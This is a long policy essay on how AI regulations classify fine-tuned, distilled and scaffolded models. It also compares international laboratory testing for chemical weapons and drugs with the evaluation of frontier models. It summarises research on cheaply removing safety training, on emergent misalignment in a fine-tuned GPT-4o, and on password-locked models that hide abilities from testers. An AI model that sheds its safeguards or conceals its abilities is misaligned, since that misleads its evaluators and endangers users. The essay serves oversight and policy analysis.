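A modifier that doesn't know the original's training compute, and can't estimate it, has to use a fallback threshold. The fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is in the systemic-risk class, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it isn't. For the original in the example, the fallback is a third of the threshold based on actual compute. For an original trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just outside the class, the threshold based on actual compute would be 3 × 10^24, about 90 times the fallback, so a modifier has good reason to ask for the compute figure.

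The rule also leaves gaps. Suppose a firm adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to that 9 × 10^24 model. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold for the class, but the firm has added only 22% and so doesn't count as a provider. On a literal reading, nobody has to notify the Commission. Three firms could also modify the model in turn, each adding 30% of the original's compute, without any of them reaching one-third. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat one of these firms as a provider.

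Modifiers can already become providers, though the European Commission's FAQ describes this as exceptional. In March 2026 Cursor released a coding model, Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor executive put Kimi's share of the finished model's compute at roughly 25%, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as Kimi's, or nine times the threshold of one-third of the original model's compute. If Kimi's training took more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, Composer 2's total is above 10^25 even if Kimi's isn't.

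Cursor might reply that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes a co-founder as saying the model can't write poems or help with taxes. The Commission excludes models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, but programming is a much broader skill than its examples, such as transcribing speech or playing chess.

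### What a little fine-tuning can do

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than the one-third rule allows. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen and colleagues did the same to Meta's model for less than $200, using a single graphics chip. The modified model refused about 1% of harmful requests and scored about as well as before on general tests.

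At $2 an hour, $200 buys 100 hours on one chip. Running at 40% of its peak speed, a chip of that generation performs about 4.5 × 10^19 floating-point operations (FLOP) in that time. Meta trained the original model on two trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A third of that is about 6,000 times what the fine-tuning used.

A copy of a model with its safeguards removed would still belong in a class defined by ability, since the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out. Whoever removed the safeguards has no provider duties, even though the copy is more dangerous than the original.

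Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unintentionally. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as recommending that AI should enslave people, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

Adding an ability is harder. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens about the subject. This is encouraging for developers who filter their data, but it doesn't help with a model that already has the knowledge and has only been trained to refuse.

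### Measuring the change in behaviour

A regulator could compare the modified model's behaviour with the original's instead of counting compute. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes two ways to do this.

Pacchiardi and colleagues' preferred method scores each model in four broad areas of ability, such as comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and adds up the differences between the original and the modified version. Suppose the original scores 5 in each area. One fine-tuned version scores 5 in three areas and 6 in the fourth, so its distance from the original is 1. Another scores 5.4 in all four, so its distance is 1.6. If the threshold were 1.5, only the second version would count as a new model. Using the largest single difference instead would put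 the first version further from the original (1 against 0.4). They prefer the sum because successive changes in the same direction add up, which makes it easier to track a model that several firms have modified.

Their other method compares answers question by question. It takes the probability each model gives to every option on a multiple-choice test and corrects for the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show:

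similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If observed agreement is 0.76 and expected agreement is 0.60, the similarity is (0.76 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.4. A score of 1 means the models always agree with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. This method can detect a narrow change only if the test has questions on the affected subject.

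The preferred method is poorly suited to dangerous abilities, because a model that improves only at hacking might show little change in four broad areas, and one that has only stopped refusing might show none. A model can also count as "new" while being just as dangerous as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies, but leave that for later work. They also leave the thresholds to policymakers and don't examine when a modified model should enter or leave the systemic-risk class.

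They want regulators to be able to predict behavioural change from quantities that are easier to measure, such as compute or the amount of data. They propose experiments that vary one kind of modification at a time, for example by rounding weights to 8, 6 and 4 bits, and measure how much the ability profile changes. Until someone has run such experiments on common fine-tuning methods, the one-third figure is an educated guess.

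### How much ability distillation passes on

A distilled model (the "student") has its own weights and may have a different architecture or developer from the model it learned from (the "teacher").

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents an example of distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company used its 671-billion-parameter R1 model to prepare about 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on them. One of these, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while R1 scored 79.8%. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen model of the same size by large-scale reinforcement learning, without a teacher model, that model scored only 47%.

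The student gained most of the teacher's mathematical ability with very little compute. Even if each example was 10,000 tokens long and the student trained on them three times, the training would have taken about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Pretraining the Qwen model on 18 trillion tokens took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the distillation would have added about 0.13%, or about 1/250 of the one-third threshold.

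Other students have learned much less. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought the students were about as good as ChatGPT, but tests showed that the students had mostly copied its style and had not improved at tasks their training examples didn't cover. DeepSeek's examples contained long worked solutions and its students were stronger to begin with, which probably explains much of the difference. A regulator can't assume that a student has its teacher's abilities just because it sounds like the teacher.

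Whether a distilled model exceeds a compute threshold can depend on whether its teacher's training is counted, and neither way of counting measures what the student learned. Suppose a firm distils the example model with 100 billion parameters into one with 10 billion. The firm pretrains the student on 5 trillion tokens (3 × 10^23 FLOP). It then uses the teacher to generate 100 billion tokens of training data, which takes about two operations per parameter per token (2 × 10^22), and trains the student on them (6 × 10^21). The total is about 3.3 × 10^23, or 3% of the EU's threshold. If the firm also had to count the teacher's training, every student of this teacher would be over the threshold, even one too small to do anything dangerous.

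### Testing for lineage

If a distilled model inherited its teacher's status, regulators would need to identify the teacher. Existing tests are much better at recognising fine-tuned models than distilled ones, because fine-tuned models start from the original's weights.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu et al., 2025) compared the weights of 21 open models in all 210 possible pairs and correctly identified every pair with a common origin. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) used only the models' answers, as an outsider would have to with a closed model. When its test identified one model as derived from another, it was right 90% to 95% of the time, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. None of the models in this second study had more than 4 billion parameters. This accuracy is good enough to justify asking a company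 for its training records, but a fine based on the test alone would sometimes punish an innocent developer.

Zhu and colleagues' test would classify a student that began with its own random weights as unrelated to its teacher. The teacher's developer can prepare for this by watermarking the model's text, which means nudging its choice of words towards a secret pattern. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) reports that a student picks up traces of the pattern, which could be detected with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. This works only if the teacher's developer added the watermark beforehand, and a student's maker could probably weaken it by having another model rephrase the text.

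Without a watermark, investigators often rely on clues. eWeek reports that Composer 2's origin came out after users noticed references to Kimi, while The Decoder credits Kimi's own staff with examining the model. Cursor's co-founder then admitted that the company should have mentioned the base model from the start. References to another model are weaker evidence of distillation, because a model can learn another's name or phrases from the many chatbot answers on ordinary web pages.

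Regulators can't rely on official compute figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to check reported training compute or whether a developer has used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

### Tools and longer running time

Scaffolding changes the setup around a model and can improve its performance without changing its weights. On a test of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 in Anthropic's standard coding tool and 65.4 in an optimised setup, according to The Decoder. UK AISI also achieved a gain of almost 40% on software problems without changing the model's weights.

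Running a model for longer can help even more. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) gave an open model repeated attempts at real software problems. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts, more than the best single-attempt system of the time (43%). If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved about 82% (1 − 0.841^10). So the extra attempts helped with problems the model could sometimes solve, but many others remained unsolved.

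Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to pick out the right one. Brown and colleagues used automatic software tests for this. A hacker has a similar check, because an attack either works or fails. Someone planning a biological weapon has no quick way to find out which of 250 plans is sound. Longer running time therefore probably matters more for cyber thresholds than for biological ones.

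In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more compute a developer would have needed to match such gains by training a bigger model. Most of the techniques they surveyed, including tools, scaffolding and low-compute fine-tuning, improved performance on the relevant tasks more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore perform on those tasks like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold, with little change to its official compute figure.

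*Beyond Training* (2026) states that no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to the compute a model uses when it runs. The paper cites earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to reach frontier abilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using a lot of compute when the model runs.

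### Legal definitions of derived models

The broadest definition of a derivative model that legislators have tried was in California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed. Its "covered model derivatives" included exact copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and copies changed in ways other than fine-tuning, such as by adding tools or removing safeguards. The bill would have required the original developer to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks.

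Under SB 1047, a firm that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. An earlier draft set the threshold at 25% of the original model's compute, as Mowshowitz explains in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The two thresholds are close for an original trained with 10^26 operations, where 25% is 2.5 × 10^25. For one trained with 10^27, 25% is 2.5 × 10^26, so the fixed threshold would have made the modifier responsible at much less compute.

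The bill's clause on smaller amounts of fine-tuning covered copies that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. Read literally, it excluded copies fine-tuned for $200. This was probably a drafting error, because the bill elsewhere required developers to guard against unsafe modifications.

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, has no separate category for derivatives. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. This can be read to mean that a startup that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model has produced one of its own. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the startup would escape most of the law's duties.

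New York's RAISE Act, as first signed in December 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The 10-billion-parameter student would have been far below this threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, its lessons and the training on them would cost about $40,000, and the total would be under $500,000 even with its own pretraining.

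New York's governor signed amendments to the Act in March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they align the Act with California's law. California's definition doesn't mention distilled models, but an article in the National Law Review, written before the amendments passed, predicted that the Act would keep covering them.

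Under the American export entry for model weights, which the Commerce Department stopped enforcing in May 2025, a modified model's status depended largely on whether the original's weights were published. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* notes that the compute total included later training such as fine-tuning, so a closed model above the threshold of 10^26 operations stayed above it after any modification. Published weights were exempt. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a model derived from them was controlled only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. Two fine-tuned models with the same abilities could therefore have different statuses, which makes sense for an export control because foreign buyers could already download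 the open original.

| | Fine-tuned by another firm | Distilled | Scaffolded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU guidelines** | Modifier becomes a provider above one-third of the original's compute | Teacher's training doesn't count | No effect on the compute total |
| **SB 1047 (vetoed)** | Derivative, or a new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations | Not a derivative, because it isn't a copy | Derivative |
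| **SB 53** | Added to the original's total | No special rule | No special rule |
| **RAISE Act as first signed** | No special rule | Covered if distillation costs over $5 million | No special rule |
| **US export entry** | Added to the total, with an allowance for open originals | No special rule | No effect on the compute total |

### One model sold as two products

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. When a Fable user makes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or model distillation, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according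 to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A list that named only "Mythos 5.2" would not cover the same weights under the name Fable. A fingerprint of the weights would match both products, provided Anthropic stores the weights in the same format for each. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews how laws, standards and academic papers use the two terms. It defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, such as the interface that handles inputs and outputs. By that definition, Fable and Mythos are two systems built on one model.

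The distinction affects testing. Fable's safeguards activate in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a test of dangerous abilities consists largely of requests that trigger them. An evaluator with only public access to Fable would often be grading Opus 4.8 instead, and could wrongly place the stronger model below a threshold. Anthropic avoided this problem in its alignment assessment by testing Mythos 5 and inferring that Fable 5 would be similarly aligned because the model is the same.

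It is better to list the weights than the system, because a thief who stole Fable's weights would have everything needed to run Mythos. But the rules on who may use a product should depend on the system. Courts already look at systems when they assign blame. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court held them responsible instead of the underlying model's developer because the app's own components had elicited the material.

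### Descent, testing or the developer

The main argument for inherited status is cost. Alibaba counted more than 100,000 models derived from its Qwen family by 2025, and if testing each one cost $10,000, the total would be more than $1 billion. Presuming that a fine-tuned model has its original's status, and letting the owner show otherwise, is much cheaper. Some owners could show this, since pruning a model or erasing its knowledge of a subject can remove abilities. Inheritance also keeps responsibility with the company that created the dangerous ability. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* argues that if someone starts with a large open model from Meta, Meta is responsible for safety.

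Descent is a poor basis for classifying a derivative that can do more than its original. About four times as much compute went into Composer 2 as into Kimi, so tests of Kimi are weak evidence of Composer 2's limits. For distilled models, descent is also hard to prove. Testing the derivative itself avoids both problems, but evaluators would have to know that the model exists, and a low score near a threshold often doesn't show whether the model is above or below it.

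The original developer can do some of this testing in advance. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that the fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold. One such test can cover thousands of derivatives that hobbyists make with less skill and money. It doesn't cover techniques invented later, and Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone will soon be able to calculate an upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model.

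A developer that keeps its weights private has more control over how others modify its model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses requiring such developers to block fine-tuning above a set amount of compute, or to refuse access to a customer that has previously breached its obligations when modifying a model. Neither measure works once people have downloaded the weights.

Legislators can avoid much of the problem by regulating the company instead of each model. New York's amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with a revenue-based one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A draft federal bill would also add a revenue threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Officials can check a company's revenue in its accounts, and distilling a model doesn't change that revenue.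 If the company's duties cover everything it builds, nobody has to decide whether its latest release is a new model or a version of an old one.

The New York and California laws still require the company to have trained a frontier model, so they don't remove the compute threshold entirely. They also place the lightest duties on small firms, yet a small firm can now distill a frontier model for tens of thousands of dollars and get much of its ability. Revenue is a sensible way to decide who can afford audits and safety staff, but a regulator worried about a small firm's distilled model would still have to test it.

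Testing a model once may not be enough. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, points out that an AI system can move into a higher risk tier under the EU's law when someone puts it to a new use. A change of tools or purpose could then trigger a new check, and the firm that runs the system will usually know about that change before the firm that trained the model does.

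## Can countries with unequal laboratories reach the same answer?

Any rule that relies on testing an item, whether a derived AI model or a drum of solvent, depends on who can run the test. All 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention use the same schedules of chemicals, but most have no laboratory that the OPCW would trust to analyse a sample from a suspected attack.

Recent OPCW tests suggest that laboratories of very different quality often identify the same chemicals. They differ more in whether they can prove what they found. For AI models, only a few governments can run the most demanding tests, and there is no agreed answer to check the results against.

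### Where the trusted laboratories are

By March 2026, the OPCW had designated 29 laboratories in 24 countries to analyse environmental samples, such as soil, according to its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). The other 169 members have none. Fourteen of the laboratories are in Europe (counting Russia) and ten are in Asia. The United States has two, and Australia, Brazil and Türkiye have one each. Brazil's is the only one in Latin America, and Africa has none.

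The OPCW had temporarily suspended four of the 29 laboratories, meaning it would not send them samples. Judging by their recent test ratings, the four are probably one of India's two laboratories and the ones in Japan, Poland and Romania.

National wealth explains only part of this pattern. Canada and Italy have no designated laboratory, while Iran and Pakistan have laboratories with top marks in each of their last three tests. Most designated laboratories belong to armed forces or defence research bodies, so a country's military interest in chemical weapons may matter as much as its income.

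Africa had a designated laboratory until recently. In July 2025, Algeria (2025) told the OPCW's Executive Council that its police laboratory was the only one on the continent so far. In a test whose results came out the following month, that laboratory correctly reported six chemicals but also reported one that wasn't there. In March 2026, the laboratory was missing from the OPCW's list of designated laboratories. The list doesn't give a reason, but the false positive is a likely one.

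Laboratories need a separate designation to analyze blood and urine samples. This work requires more sensitive instruments, and the designation has its own tests. In the tenth of these tests, a French laboratory helped prepare the samples and a Dutch one helped evaluate the results (OPCW, 2025).

### How a laboratory qualifies

To be designated, a laboratory needs accreditation and good results in three consecutive proficiency tests, which the OPCW holds twice a year. One designated laboratory prepares the samples by adding ("spiking") chemicals that the participants have to find, and another helps mark the answers. According to Atas's slides for a 2026 event hosted by Türkiye's disaster agency, each participant receives a parcel with two sets of three items: the sample, a blank of similar material without the added chemicals, and a control with known chemicals. The participant has 15 days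 to report.

A laboratory gets an A if it finds every spiked chemical and supports each with enough data. In a test with seven chemicals, a laboratory that identifies six gets a B, four or five a C, and fewer a D. A laboratory that reports a false positive gets an F, however many of its other answers are right. Algeria's laboratory reported one, so it got a lower rating than a Malaysian laboratory that proved only one of the seven chemicals. The OPCW treats a false positive as a worse error than a missed chemical in these tests, which makes sense when a false positive could lead to a government being accused of using nerve gas.

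To qualify, a laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B. Suppose it has a 48% chance of an A and a 32% chance of a B each time, the shares among regular participants in the latest test with published results. If its results are independent, its chance of qualifying on three tests is:

0.48³ + 3 × 0.48² × 0.32 ≈ 0.33

A typical participant would therefore fail two times in three.

| Rating | 57th test (April to August 2025) | 58th test (October 2025 to March 2026) |
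|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | 12 |
| **B** | 2 | 8 |
| **C** | 8 | 3 |
| **D** | 3 | 2 |
| **F, false positive** | 1 | 0 |
| **F, late report** | 1 | 0 |
| **Regular participants** | 17 | 25 |

In the 58th test, 22 of the 25 regular participants reported all seven chemicals, but only 12 supplied enough data for all seven (OPCW, 2026). Hungary's military laboratory named every chemical but received no credit for any. Five of the eight laboratories with a B lost their only point on the same chemical, which all five had reported but not adequately documented.

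In this test, 88% of the laboratories would have given an inspector the right list of chemicals, and 48% would have given a list that could be defended if challenged. The first figure may overstate how well they would do in practice, because participants know that a sample contains something relevant to the Convention, while an analyst testing a drum from a port doesn't.

Laboratories can also reach different answers when a chemical is unfamiliar. In the 57th test, according to OPCW (2025), at least 11 of the 16 laboratories that reported on time missed the same chemical.

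### Candidates in Africa

Six African laboratories took part in the 58th test. The laboratories in Nigeria and South Africa each got a B, and one in Morocco got a C. The other three were trial participants, which receive no rating. Of these, a second Moroccan laboratory proved the presence of all seven chemicals, Kenya's proved three, and Tanzania's reported six but proved none.

Nigeria's laboratory, which belongs to its food and drug regulator, had received a C in the previous test. It could meet the performance rule with a B followed by two As, around March 2027 at the earliest if the OPCW keeps to its usual timetable. Until an African laboratory qualifies, the OPCW has to send any sample taken in Africa to another continent.

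Designated laboratories exist in China, Iran, Russia and the United States, so the answer isn't left to one bloc of countries. At least two laboratories must analyse each sample. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that the OPCW keeps its choice of laboratories secret, so a government can't check whether its rivals' laboratories worked on its case. The secrecy protects laboratories from pressure but makes it harder to reassure a government that distrusts the result.

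### The UN's drug exercises

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) runs a similar programme for drug laboratories, but mainly to help them find their own mistakes. It sends out samples twice a year, according to the *International Collaborative Exercises (ICE) Guidelines for importing test and reference samples*. Laboratories can choose seized materials, urine or both. The samples include internationally controlled drugs, new psychoactive substances and the products the body breaks them down into. Active participants that are short of money can get extra help.

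More than 400 laboratories from over 110 countries have taken part since the exercises began, according to UNODC's *International Collaborative Exercises (ICE) Programme*. The programme is free for national laboratories and much broader than the OPCW's. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs once invited governments to consider having UNODC certify laboratories as well, and UNODC (2010) consulted a panel of forensic experts about the idea.

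UNODC gives each laboratory a random code that changes every round, according to its *International Collaborative Exercises ICE 2017 round 2 summary report Biological Specimens*. A laboratory can therefore admit a weakness without embarrassing its government, so it has less reason to avoid taking part. However, outsiders can't follow a laboratory from one round to the next or tell which countries keep missing new drugs. They mostly hear about successes that laboratories announce themselves. In February 2026, for example, the Philippine drug agency said its laboratory had identified all eight unknown components in four vials, according to The Manila Times' *PDEA laboratory passes intl forensic proficiency testing* (2026).

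One successful round in Manila is poor evidence of how often laboratories elsewhere recognise a new drug. The number of new substances each country has ever reported is better evidence, though indirect. UNODC's *Current NPS Threats VI*, from 2023, counted 141 countries and territories that had reported any. Fourteen had identified at least 300 each, while 101 had reported fewer than 50. A low count could mean that a country has few new drugs on its streets, or that its laboratories fail to recognise even common ones.

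Differences in laboratory equipment particularly affect class entries. Two countries could copy the American definition of fentanyl-related substances word for word. If one has magnetic resonance instruments and the other has only an old spectral library, the second will in practice control only the members of the class that someone else has already measured.

### Customs laboratories

Customs laboratories do a wider range of work than drug or weapons laboratories. They may have to tell honey from glucose syrup or examine a suspected drug precursor. WCO News' *Customs laboratories* (2015) notes that their staff need to know both chemistry and customs law, because they classify products as well as identify them. Most customs administrations had their own laboratory by then, but the laboratories varied greatly in staff, equipment and accredited methods.

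Two customs laboratories entered the OPCW's 2025 tests, and neither came close to qualifying. Italy's proved the identity of two of the seven chemicals in the 57th test and five in the 58th. India's central revenue laboratory submitted its report too late to be scored. The tests are ambitious for a customs service, and most customs services have probably never tried them.

The World Customs Organization sends chemists to advise governments and trains other chemists abroad. In 2014 it opened a regional laboratory inside Japan's central customs laboratory in Kashiwa to train officials from Asia and the Pacific. Chemists from developing countries could spend about seven weeks there, after a week at the organization's headquarters in Brussels. European customs laboratories have had their own network since 1999, with a shared directory of analytical methods.

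In Ethiopia, the advisers suggested that customs could use an existing national testing body, because a separate laboratory might duplicate it. They also proposed a small laboratory at the Kaliti warehouse, where customs cleared about 90% of all imports. A border service with a few hours to decide may find a modest instrument at that warehouse more useful than an excellent one across the city.

### Do the remedies work?

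International bodies have tried four main ways to close the gap: shared data, physical samples, training at stronger laboratories and advice from a distance.

Shared data are easy to copy. The OPCW issued a new release of its analytical database in January 2026, and UNODC (2026) reports that its early warning database passed 1,500 new substances in August. But a database's contents depend on who contributes. UNODC noted in late 2025 that only a limited number of countries supplied figures on drug samples, and it did not list Africa among those countries' regions. A library match alone also isn't enough for the OPCW, which grades laboratories on supporting data they must produce themselves.

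Reference samples solve a different problem, since a laboratory can run them on its own instrument. UNODC ships both reference and test samples, and its import guidelines are needed because controlled drugs normally require official permission to enter a country. Getting that permission delays delivery, even though the samples are free.

The OPCW pairs weaker laboratories with stronger ones for training and exchanges staff between them. It also helps move surplus equipment from rich countries to poorer ones, according to its *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Sixth Session* (2022). Its notices for 2026 list skills courses for African chemists in Pretoria and for Latin American chemists in Madrid, and a four-day course for chemists who support customs services. UNODC has given technical assistance to over 300 laboratories, by its own count.

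Remote advice reaches the most people. UNODC and its partners held an online forensic symposium in September 2025 that brought together more than 1,000 experts from over 100 countries, according to Forensic Magazine's *Tackling Drug Challenges through Global Forensic Collaboration*. An expert elsewhere can interpret a spectrum by email in an hour, but she can't repair a broken instrument or testify that she handled the sample.

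There is little evidence that any of this improves results. Eleven laboratories received marks for their reports in both the 57th and 58th OPCW tests. Nine improved and two stayed the same, more probably because the 58th test was easier than because of training, since the nine include laboratories as different as Japan's and Slovakia's. To measure the effect of training, the OPCW would have to compare laboratories that received it with similar ones that didn't, on the same test.

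UNODC surveyed recipients of its help in 2013 and reported replies from 157 institutions in more than 48 countries. Recipients can say whether a kit arrived and whether they used it, but their satisfaction is weak evidence that they can now identify a new drug. The collaborative exercises could provide better evidence if UNODC published how the same group of laboratories performed before and after receiving help, still without naming them.

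### Which governments can test a frontier model?

Computing power is the smallest obstacle when a model's weights are public. The example model with 100 billion parameters fits in the memory of four ordinary data-centre chips. Suppose an institute gives it 1,000 tasks and it processes a million tokens on each. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes:

2 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^20 FLOP

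This is about one 60,000th of the compute used to train the model. Larger models, repeated attempts and fine-tuning would increase the cost, but many governments could still afford it.

Skilled staff are harder to find. Testing whether a model can hack requires people who can hack, and testing whether it can help with biological weapons requires biologists with security clearance. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, while the EU's evaluation unit has 36 people. Testing a single model could occupy all of a small country's specialists.

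Access to closed models depends mostly on their developers. An institute with an ordinary customer account can test only the product with its safeguards on, which is the difficulty with Claude Fable. For a useful test, the institute needs a version with fewer safeguards, preferably before release, and sometimes permission to fine-tune it or read its reasoning. Britain and the United States have obtained early access through voluntary agreements with leading companies. The EU can demand access by law. Most other governments have no agreement and little to offer in exchange for one.

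### What the institutes found when they tested together

Ten members, including Kenya, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In its first pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results.

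The network ran two larger exercises in 2025 and published reports on them in 2026. The first, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models worked in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about subjects such as violent crime and privacy. Both another AI model and human reviewers marked the answers.

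The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI marker both varied by language. An institute that tested only in English could therefore have missed a weakness that its counterpart in Nairobi would find. The members recommended translations that fit the local culture and clearer instructions for human markers, much like a chemist's standard operating procedure.

The second exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Institutes from nine members took part, but the American one did not. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The institutes tested both open and closed models, but concentrated on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models.

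These were exercises in method, so they don't show whether two institutes would put the same model in the same legal category. The OPCW's test is so informative because a laboratory puts the chemicals in the sample, so the OPCW knows the correct answer. These exercises had no known answer to check results against, because nobody knows a frontier model's true abilities. If two institutes get different scores, neither can prove that the other is wrong.

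The network could test institutes with the equivalent of a spiked sample. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. The network could send every institute such a model without the password and see which institutes uncovered the ability. It could also send a model with nothing hidden, as the blank, to catch false positives. An institute that succeeded with a small locked model might still fail with a frontier one, but repeated failure would be a good reason not to rely on its low scores.

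### Should one body decide?

A single international body could test each model or substance once and give every country the same answer. This would help most where national testing is weakest. If a thorough evaluation cost $2 million, 30 governments running it separately would spend $60 million in total and might still disagree. A company would also have one set of testers inside its systems instead of 30.

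*Governance of superintelligence*, published by OpenAI's leaders in 2023, suggested an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency that would inspect AI projects above a threshold of capability or computing power and test whether they met safety standards. Drug control already has a partly central system. Experts at the World Health Organization assess a substance, and the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on whether to control it. But national laboratories and courts still decide whether a particular powder falls under those controls.

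Governments have been reluctant to give up that second decision. In the dispute over salts, the Convention's members rejected their own scientists' advice on what the schedules cover, although the chemistry was not in doubt. A government would probably resist even more if an international body could restrict a model that its leading company had spent billions of dollars to train. A criminal court also couldn't convict someone just because an office abroad had classified the item, since the defendant is entitled to challenge the evidence.

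Secrecy is a more practical objection. A body that held the weights of every frontier model would be a major target for spies, and its hacking tests might uncover security flaws that member governments would rather exploit than report. Inspectors could work on the developer's premises and take away only the results, much as OPCW inspectors can use software that hides the rest of a company's recipe. But the other members would then have to trust results they couldn't reproduce.

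A mistake by a central body could also affect every country at once. Suppose each of two institutes misclassifies a borderline model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases, and any disagreement will show that the classification needs rechecking. A single body provides no such check. Two institutes that use the same benchmarks and scaffold lose much of this safeguard, so the network's work on common methods makes results easier to compare but shared mistakes more likely.

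The hardest objection to meet is that the body would depend on a few countries. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and either government could cripple the body by telling its companies not to cooperate. The body would also compete with those companies for staff and might need their chips. Poorer members could vote on the rules but would have little means of checking how the body applied them. Most of the Convention's members are now in roughly the same position with chemical samples.

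*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a smaller role for the central body, which would certify countries' systems of oversight and leave each country to regulate its own companies. Certified countries could refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified ones. This arrangement is easier to reconcile with sovereignty, and it resembles the way the OPCW tests laboratories and leaves the analysis to them. It would still need a test that a weak regulator could fail, and members willing to let the body deny certification to a powerful country.
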